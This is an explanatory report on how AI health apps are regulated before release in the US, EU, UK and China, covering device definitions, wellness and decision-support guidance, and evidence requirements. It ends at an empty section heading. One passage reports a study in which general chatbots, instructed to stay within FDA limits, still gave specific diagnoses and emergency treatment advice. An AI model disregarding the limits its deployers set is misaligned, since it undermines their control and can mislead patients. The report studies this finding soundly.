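# Regulating AI health apps before public release: testing, accountability and transparency

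## What AI health apps are and how products reach patients

An AI health app is software for patients or the general public that uses artificial intelligence to inform, advise, monitor, diagnose or treat. Some are legally medical devices because their makers intend them for a medical purpose. A regulator or an authorised body may have to check these before they are sold. Many others reach the public without such a check.

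In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency responsible for checking medicines and medical devices before their release. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech. Meanwhile, consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on generative AI, were answering the public's health questions without FDA review.

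### Five kinds of app

A sleep and fitness coach reads data from a phone or wristband and suggests when to go to bed or how hard to train. Henry explains in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated* that FDA guidance from January 2026 allows such products to stay outside device oversight if they make no claim to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2024 Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that turns a user's readings into personal wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no FDA submission. Users may not notice where wellness stops and medicine starts. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, points out that people with depression use apps for "emotional well-being" and people with heart disease wear devices that promise better heart health. In an essay summarised by Craven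 (2026) in *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*, Whyte argues that many of these users reasonably assume someone has tested the product rigorously.

A symptom checker takes a description of symptoms and returns possible causes, usually with advice on whether to see a doctor. Older ones asked a fixed series of questions, while newer ones use a language model and accept whatever the user types.

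A therapy chatbot holds conversations meant to relieve a mental health problem. The company Limbic, for example, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. It takes part in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

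Unlike all of these, a general chatbot with a health feature has uses outside medicine. ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI interpret lab results, explain diagnoses and help patients prepare for appointments (Medical Economics, 2026). Many people ask chatbots health questions without using the health feature. PBS (2026) reported on a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who consults ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

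An AI that issues prescriptions does more than give advice, because prescribing is a medical act. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has compared hypothetical software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat with no clinician involved to software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both would take action, but a mistake in the stroke case could do far more harm.

### How many people use them

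Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. For these people, a general chatbot serves as a symptom checker, whatever its maker calls it. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. About 95% of users find the information at least somewhat helpful, but the survey did not measure its accuracy.

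Other polls found similar shares over different periods. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of adults had done so in the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. A West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025 found that roughly a quarter of adults had done so in the past 30 days. Use is also growing. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites KFF figures showing that 29% of adults now use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

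Many of these users consult a professional after asking AI about their health, but others do not. KFF found that 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. In a YouGov survey, only 8% of Americans named AI as their first stop for health information, behind search engines (24%) and health professionals (22%). All these figures are American and cover chatbots and similar tools, so they are of little use for estimating how many people own a watch or sleep tracker that runs on AI.

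### Who oversees them

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health reviews medical devices, including software. It does not usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against a company whose app does not do what its advertising promises, whether or not the app is a medical device. Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, describes the two agencies as a "meaningful but limited framework" for wellness products. US states license doctors and pharmacists and decide who may practise medicine. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites those state rules as one reason to expect clinical AI to keep supporting clinicians rather than making decisions alone.

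In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and devices, and keeps the register that a device must be on before it is sold. The European Union has no single equivalent. Instead, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class and issue the certificates that manufacturers need. National authorities appoint and supervise these bodies. App stores are the last step before an app reaches patients. Apple and Google check each app against their own rules but do not run clinical tests.

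### The ordinary route, and the short one

Development of a medical device normally begins with a written statement of its intended use. The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the device, turns that statement into measurable requirements, called "design inputs". For a program that marks suspicious nodules on chest scans, these cover the patients and scanners it is meant for, the share of nodules it must find, and the number of false alarms it may raise. Engineers train the model on one set of scans and test it on another. They then verify that the program meets the requirements and validate that the finished product works for the radiologists who will use it. The company keeps the records in its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products.

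Review comes next, and in the United States it usually takes months. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) had used this pathway by July 2025. A new type of product with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, normally with clinical studies. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer collects complaints, reports deaths and serious injuries to the regulator, and tests the product again when it changes the design. A large enough change requires another review.

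The typical AI device authorised through this route reads images for a specialist and does not talk to patients. The FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). By MedTech Dive's count, the agency authorised 331 of them in 2025, the most in any year. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that radiology accounts for 76.5% of the 1,430 devices the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2025, while psychiatry, the field to which a therapy chatbot would belong, accounts for none.

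One product may be an exception to the statement that none of the devices is generative. On 25 June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model, the type of generative model behind chatbots, McGuireWoods reports. Yet in September the government's spokesperson still put the number of generative devices at zero, probably because of how the FDA defines the term. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, applies it only to devices in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*, a vendor's account, quotes one description of the UpDoc clearance as a "cage built around" the language model, as opposed to an authorisation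 of the model itself. FDA's public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* did not help settle the question when it was updated in July 2025, because it carried a note that the agency was still developing ways to identify devices with language-model functions. It is therefore safer to say that the FDA had authorised no device that it counted as generative.

A developer can release an app to the public without taking any of these steps. They can rent access to a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on), write a page of instructions telling it to act as a symptom checker, attach a chat window to a website and open it to everyone within days. Releasing it through an app store would add a check against the store's rules, which a website avoids. If the product meets the legal definition of a device, its maker may be breaking the law by skipping review. But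 the maker is responsible for seeking permission, and nothing in the publishing process enforces that duty.

Established companies tend to be more careful and often avoid regulated features. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling administrative work.

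### Why generative AI strains the route

The nodule program takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output, so a tester can collect a representative sample of scans, compare the program's marks with the right answers and estimate how often it will err in use. This method fails when users can type anything. A user may combine lab values, vital signs and a life story in a way the developers never saw, and two people with the same illness will describe it differently and leave out different facts. The FDA conceded in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The paper sets no policy, and it drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How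 should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Even a single question is hard to test, because the same words can produce a different answer each time. Suppose a symptom checker gives a dangerous reply to one particular question once in every 100 attempts. A tester who asks it once has a 99% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester must ask about 300 times, and other questions need their own repeated tests. A bad answer may also be hard to recognize, because generative models sometimes produce false statements that read as authentic, called hallucinations. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look again, but lay users are less able to spot an error, which Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports as a reason for tighter controls on patient-facing tools.

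Regulators sort devices by intended use, but a model that can do many things has no obvious limit to its uses. The FDA gives the example of a foundation model that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and could also power a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Unlike a step counter, a fitness coach that runs on a language model can respond to a question about chest pain, unless its maker has effectively blocked the subject. The agency wrote that it may struggle to decide how risky a device is and which requirements apply when the limits are this loose.

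Finally, an app can change even when its maker does nothing. The company that sells the app usually did not build the underlying model and often has limited insight into how it works. For example, a therapy chatbot might pass its tests in March on a model that the supplier replaces in June. Even if the app's own code stayed the same, the March results would be for a different product. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes its design, but generative systems may change continuously or drift in performance without a distinct change that triggers this requirement. The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes and is seeking comment on the question (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

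Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks the problem starts before testing. A pass mark has to come from the design inputs, which are the measurable requirements the manufacturer writes at the outset. The FDA has not discussed how to write them for a product whose answers vary. For the nodule program, "find 90% of nodules" would do as a requirement, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for a chatbot that must respond well to whatever a frightened person types.

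## Which apps need permission before release

### The American test

US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. Two apps with identical code can therefore have different legal status if one company sells its app for fitness and the other sells it for finding heart disease. The FDA infers this purpose, known as the "intended use", from the maker's claims, the labelling and the product's design.

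In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the definition of a medical device by removing five kinds of software function. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA by Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists these as administrative support for a health facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of data, and some clinical decision support. The lifestyle exclusion matters most to the maker of a patient-facing AI app. It covers software that encourages healthy living and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

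The exclusions apply to individual functions, not whole products. If a sleep-coaching app adds a detector for sleep apnoea, the detector is a device function, so the FDA can review it but not the coaching.

Even an app that counts as a medical device may not need review before sale. The law exempts many low-risk types of device, and for some others the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. An app needs permission only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and no exclusion, exemption or enforcement discretion applies.

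### Software for doctors, and why patients' software differs

Clinical decision support gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria that Congress wrote for it. A function escapes device law only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
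2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An app can fail the first criterion without using images from a hospital scanner. An ordinary photo becomes a medical image once software examines it for a medical purpose, so an app that assesses moles from phone photos fails. Repeated measurements count as a pattern, so a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. The FDA treats even five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor as a pattern.

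Software for patients cannot meet the third criterion, because Congress limited it to software for a "health care professional". The FDA takes that to mean someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. It says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives the example of an insulin calculator for people with diabetes. The fourth criterion is also written for a trained reader who can notice and overrule a bad recommendation. A program that lists likely diagnoses from typed symptoms may therefore be exempt if a doctor uses it but count as a device if a patient does.

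It is disputed whether a generative model can meet the fourth criterion, even for doctors. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that it cannot, because a language model produces text from probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation it adds afterwards is generated the same way. Its references may be invented or may not support the point, and a doctor would have to look up each one to find out.

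The FDA's own reading is less strict in places. The agency asks for a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation studies, which a company can write for a language model. But it also gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, which does not qualify for exemption from device law partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. A generative product would have difficulty meeting that requirement. Even when a decision-support function is exempt, the health secretary can, after notice and public comment, order it back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

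### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on wellness products and its guidance on decision support. The agency uses guidance, which is not binding, to tell companies how it interprets the law and where it intends to enforce it. It published both documents without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

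The wellness document had the larger effect on consumer apps. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, over a feature that estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so device law applied even if the feature was marketed for wellness. It has since abandoned that position. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product that uses a non-invasive sensor to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability can count as a general wellness product. The FDA uses this term for low-risk products for healthy living that it does not seek to regulate as devices.

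To meet the conditions, the maker must intend the readings solely for wellness, must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device, and must not use it to steer medical treatment. Values that resemble clinical ones must be validated, but the maker's own testing is enough. When a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, the app may suggest that a professional's evaluation could be helpful. It must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or show a clinical threshold.

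Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers in this field, doubt that these conditions are consistent. The FDA allows clinical values if the maker has validated them, but it forbids diagnostic thresholds and refers to a separate "range appropriate for general wellness use" that nobody has defined. They also expect users to be confused when they learn that they should see a doctor but not why.

In the same document, the FDA still permits a claim that exercise "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure", but disqualifies products whose labelling refers to specific diseases. The disqualification follows the passage on sensors, so it may apply only to products that report bodily measurements, though the FDA does not say this explicitly.

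The FDA did not change its definition of a general wellness product or its test for low risk. A product still fails that test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The policy therefore still excludes a wearable that estimates glucose through microneedles, even if its maker never mentions diabetes. The FDA also warns that a product covered by the policy is not necessarily safe or effective.

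Wellness software has stronger legal protection from FDA regulation than wellness hardware. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress excluded lifestyle software by statute, while other wellness products depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The agency could withdraw that discretion by publishing another document.

The main change on decision support concerns software that gives a doctor one answer instead of a list. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a single specific output as a reason to regulate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) records complaints, including from the chairman of the Senate health committee, that the older approach imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion,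 but it now says it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The FDA will also leave some risk scores unregulated, such as a program that predicts a patient's future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, for a doctor to consider. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency still intends to oversee it as a device, because the doctor has little time to question the prediction. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody knows where the line falls between those two cases.

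In the new text, the FDA also asks for less detail about how software reaches a recommendation, which helps companies that want to keep their algorithms private. It moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, and on 29 January it reissued the document without a reference it had missed. Moving the discussion has little practical effect, because software for urgent decisions fails one of the criteria either way.

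Reactions differed on safety. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) write that the FDA relaxed key requirements and that research must keep up with tools now entering use. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they see risks to patients from scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

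The January documents changed almost nothing for patient-facing symptom checkers, which are still medical devices if their makers offer them for diagnosis.

### One heart app, seven versions

Suppose a company sells an app that reads a wristband's optical sensor. The table below shows the app's status under the FDA's January guidance. Every row uses the same sensor and changes only the app's claims and outputs, except the last, which also changes who receives them.

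| What the company claims | What the app displays | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep your heart in good shape" | Workouts and energy used | Not a device: lifestyle software |
| "Understand your recovery" | Pulse and validated blood pressure estimates, beside sleep data | General wellness product |
| "Understand your recovery" | The same, plus a note that a professional's evaluation may be helpful | General wellness product |
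| "Understand your recovery" | The same, but the note calls the reading abnormal and mentions hypertension | Device |
| "Medical-grade blood pressure" | Pulse and blood pressure estimates, with no note | Device |
| "Detects atrial fibrillation" | A warning to the user of a possible irregular heart rhythm | Device |
| "Helps cardiologists detect atrial fibrillation" | The same finding, sent only to a doctor | Device: it analyses a sensor pattern, so it fails the first criterion |

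Changing one sentence moves the app across the line between the third and fourth rows. The app now gives the user a medical conclusion, although its measurement is no more accurate or dangerous than before. The fifth row shows that advertising alone can also move an app across that line.

Once the app counts as a medical device, the company would normally need 510(k) clearance or De Novo authorisation before selling that version. Apple used the De Novo process in 2018 for the electrocardiogram and irregular-rhythm features of its watch.

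As the table shows, a company with evidence that a user may have hypertension has an incentive to tell the user less, because it can then avoid review. That may protect people from false alarms by an unreviewed product, but it also gives someone with a real problem a vaguer warning.

### The European route

The European Union also looks first at what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. It excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, so the first version of the heart app would not be a device there either.

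Rule 11 sets the risk class for software that counts as a device. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

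Manufacturers of Class I software can normally declare for themselves that their product meets the rules. Software in Class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body. Symptom checkers and apps that detect irregular heart rhythms will almost always need one because they inform diagnosis.

Europe has no general exemption for doctors' tools like the one in the United States. According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024), European rules put decision-support software in at least a moderate risk class, while the United States exempts some software that gives non-urgent advice. Prof Valmed uses an OpenAI model to search a curated collection of guidelines and medical literature and answer clinicians' questions. In 2025 it became the first language-model product to receive European certification as a Class IIb device, according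 to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. A company selling a similar tool to doctors in the United States could at least argue that it needed no review.

These rules may not always be enforced. *New regulatory thinking* judged in early 2024 that the way companies were offering Europeans chatbots that claim to give medical advice was "likely illegal".

Rule 11 also determines whether the EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. The Act treats an AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, as "high-risk" if device law requires a notified body to assess it. This includes an AI symptom checker in Class IIa, but Class I software is not high-risk by this route. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must run a risk management system, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and show adequate accuracy,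 robustness and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these points together with the device requirements. Separate disclosure duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI, do not depend on the risk class.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to device makers. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they would have applied to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council accepted that date in May 2026. Until August 2028, an AI device needs certification only under the device rules.

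The Commission's plan to revise the device rules is less advanced. In December 2025 it proposed rewriting Rule 11 so that more software could fall into lower classes. It also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would apply to them only if the EU added those requirements through device legislation. If the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, some apps that now need a notified body could go on sale without one, and manufacturers may never face the full high-risk duties in their present form.

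### The British route

Great Britain still classifies software under rules from an older EU directive, which had no equivalent of Rule 11. An app that analyses typed symptoms can often fit in Class I. Its manufacturer then assesses the app, declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA. No outside organisation examines the evidence first. In higher classes, an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) must examine it.

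A company could thus offer the same symptom checker in Manchester on its own declaration but need a certificate to sell it in Dublin, or in Belfast, since Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025 to advise on reform, found that many AI products are in the lowest risk class because their makers declared them to be. An app's registration with the MHRA therefore shows patients that a manufacturer has accepted legal responsibility for it, but gives little indication of whether anyone independent has tested it.

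The MHRA has said since 2022 that it intends to move more software into higher classes. In the meantime, Great Britain also accepts devices with European certification, so some apps sold there have passed a notified body's review that British rules did not require.

### Rules that ignore medical purpose

China regulates public chatbots before release, whether or not they are for health. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system, and an app built on a model that has already gone through it usually needs only a lighter local registration.

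The measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. This reverses the American pattern, because a public AI wellness coach must comply with the filing rule while a hospital's internal diagnostic assistant can be exempt. Device law may still cover the hospital's assistant.

The assessment mainly concerns prohibited political content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. Health is a smaller part of it. The technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) lists medical information and psychological counselling among the services where inaccurate answers are a safety risk, but a filing does not replace a clinical review.

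The United States has no such rule, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. It is one of three major bills that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. Because the MONITOR Act covers models, it would affect most health apps only indirectly. A company that built a symptom checker on an approved model would still have to work out whether the FDA considered the app a medical device.

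None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, some of which restrict AI therapy. Federal politicians disagree about whether to override state AI laws. Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, write that Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws from one bill and similar language from another, and that the president then tried to limit state rules by executive order.

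### Can a disclaimer defeat the test?

A general chatbot can tell a user that a rash looks like shingles even if its terms of service disclaim any medical purpose. If only the maker's intent matters, the maker seems able to avoid review by denying any medical intent.

A disclaimer offers little protection to an app that only checks symptoms. To decide whether something is a general wellness product, the FDA looks at its advertising, user interface and functionality as well as its formal statement of purpose. A company that names its product after a doctor, asks users where it hurts and returns a ranked list of diseases has shown that the product is meant to help diagnose disease, although the FDA may not notice it for a long time.

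General chatbots are harder to regulate. A legal analysis in National Law Review concludes that the FDA could not regulate a chatbot as a device merely because its maker knows that people use it for medical advice. The company would have to promote or encourage that use. This is a lawyer's reading, and the FDA could test a broader one in court, but it fits a definition based on intent. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the outcome, which is that the public increasingly uses general models for clinical decisions even though their makers state that people should not.

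The case for regulating ChatGPT Health as a medical device is stronger than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built and marketed it for health questions. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people to care, which would make it an unregulated device, and that the FDA should intervene. OpenAI's best reply is that explaining a lab result or preparing someone for an appointment is education. The outcome would depend on how the product responds when users ask what is wrong with them.

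In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave two general models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, simulated clinical situations and compared the replies with the FDA's criteria for decision support. They counted a reply as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or advice for a time-critical emergency. Both models readily produced such output across a range of scenarios.

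The researchers had also instructed the models to stay within the FDA's limits, but the models still exceeded them. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that this happened most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA is least willing to exempt software in emergencies, but a model that stayed within the limits and withheld urgent advice from someone whose companion had collapsed might do more harm than one that exceeded them.

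The study is good evidence that a written instruction cannot reliably confine a general model to a non-medical role. Developers have since replaced both models, so the results do not show how often current models depart from such instructions. The study also measured whether answers were device-like, which does not establish whether they were correct or dangerous. It does not prove that the makers broke the law. The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), described the output as a violation of the FDA's requirements. In the published version, Weissman and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results suggest a need for regulation if anyone formally deploys such models for clinical use. The published wording matches the statute better, because a model's output alone does not make it a device.

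Congress could change that by telling the FDA to judge products by what they do. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants Congress to make the FDA clarify which health AI counts as a wellness product, so that companies cannot avoid oversight by denying a medical purpose. In August 2026, it called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine.

However, a rule based purely on output would make every capable general chatbot a medical device, because they can all produce a diagnosis. The FDA would have to review them all, or their makers would have to block the health questions that a third of American adults now ask. A narrower rule could apply to products that companies promote for health, and to general chatbots whose makers can see heavy medical use and have designed features around it. This would cover ChatGPT Health but not every general chatbot.

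### The case for leaving low-risk tools alone

Stricter rules can also make products worse. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers of decision-support software for doctors remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts and specific probabilities, to keep it from being classed as a medical device. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) reports that some manufacturers have abandoned promising products because of the cost and complexity of authorisation, while others avoid explicit medical claims or present their products as wellness tools.

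Both accounts support lighter regulation where a mistake would do little damage. If a sleep-coaching app wrongly recommends an earlier bedtime, the user loses an evening. A review lasting months would cost far more than it saved, especially for small companies. But when a company rewords its claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, that also supports the critics, because the product may be as risky as it was before.

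RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. It also reports that the FDA had authorised one of 26 digital pathology devices on sale in Europe and Britain. One company's chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad, but only five under its American authorisation.

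These gaps are large, and patients may be missing useful products. But the gaps are little help in deciding whether to exempt low-risk apps, because the examples analyse medical images and would need review under any of the exclusions above. Europe also generally requires a notified body to assess them. The figures are better evidence that the FDA's review is slow or demanding than that fewer products should go through it. They also don't show how many of the devices available only in Europe work well.

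Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has argued for looser rules on software for doctors. In an early 2025 article, *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he asked the agency to return to an older reading of the Cures Act that would exempt more decision-support software from review. MedTech Dive noted that Gottlieb was then a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, a medical AI company. The January 2026 guidance loosened the rules, but less than he wanted.

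His later proposal is more specific. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that he wants Congress to create a separate legal category for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

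There is a reasonable case for treating teaching hospitals differently from companies that sell AI models. A teaching hospital can test a model on the patients it will serve, watch the results and switch it off, and its doctors remain responsible for care. A company that sells the same model to hundreds of hospitals has less control over how each one uses it. But the teaching hospital would be judging its own product, and it may lack the staff or money to do that well. Congress would have to decide who checks the hospital's evidence, and what happens when the hospital shares a successful model with one that has different patients.

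## What testing is required or proposed before release

American and European law both require the manufacturer of a medical device to produce evidence in proportion to the risk, and to propose and defend what that evidence will be. Neither sets a particular test for an AI symptom checker. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how the evidence requirement should work for generative AI, but it has not settled on an answer.

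### The three American routes

In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer compares its product with an older one, the "predicate", which must have the same intended use. If the two products use different technology, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory and software tests are enough for most 510(k) devices. For AI that analyzes medical images, the main evidence is usually a test on stored scans that the developers kept out of training, sometimes with a study of radiologists working with and without the program. The manufacturer does not have to show that the product improves patients' outcomes.

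A nodule detector has many older devices that can serve as predicates, but a chatbot that tells patients which diseases they may have would probably have none. UpDoc's conversational product did receive 510(k) clearance. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), published by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, dates the clearance to 23 December 2025 and describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. That design probably helped, because reviewers could compare the protocol with older software.

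De Novo review has no predicate, so the manufacturer has to show directly that the benefits outweigh the risks and that specific rules for this type of product, called special controls, can keep the risks acceptable. This often takes clinical data. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist reading them, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 90% of those who did not. A De Novo product can serve as a predicate, so the tests the FDA accepts from the first therapy chatbot will shape what it asks of later ones.

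Premarket approval is the route for Class III devices, such as those that sustain life. The manufacturer must provide scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the supporting clinical study is normally prospective. If the study puts participants at significant risk, the FDA must permit it before it starts. An AI that began clot-dissolving treatment on its own might need premarket approval.

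Before applying, companies can ask the FDA in writing what reviewers will accept. Innolitics did so in October 2024, asking whether one language model could grade another's test answers. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has also given "breakthrough designation" to a handful of generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. The designation brings earlier and more frequent advice from reviewers but doesn't change the standard of evidence.

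### Clinical evaluation in Europe

Every medical device in the European Union needs a clinical evaluation, even a Class I device that no notified body examines. The manufacturer writes a plan, gathers published literature and its own data, and judges whether this evidence shows that the device is safe and performs as claimed.

EU guidance from 2020 divides the evidence needed for software into three parts. The maker of a symptom checker would first have to show that the symptoms it asks about are associated with the diseases it names, and the medical literature may be enough for this. The maker would also have to show that the software processes what users enter correctly and reliably. Finally, it would have to show that the answers are clinically useful for the people who will use the app, which requires data from patients or something close to it.

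Manufacturers must run a new study on people mainly for implants and Class III devices, and some of those are exempt. The manufacturer of a Class IIa symptom checker can rely on the literature, tests with stored patient records and data from an equivalent device. Equivalence is hard to show for a chatbot, because both products must use similar algorithms, and a competing product may run on a different language model or a later version of the same one. The manufacturer decides how much evidence is enough and justifies that decision to the notified body, which accepts or rejects the reasoning. Great Britain also requires a clinical evaluation, even for the many apps that manufacturers place in Class I.

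### The discussion paper of August 2026

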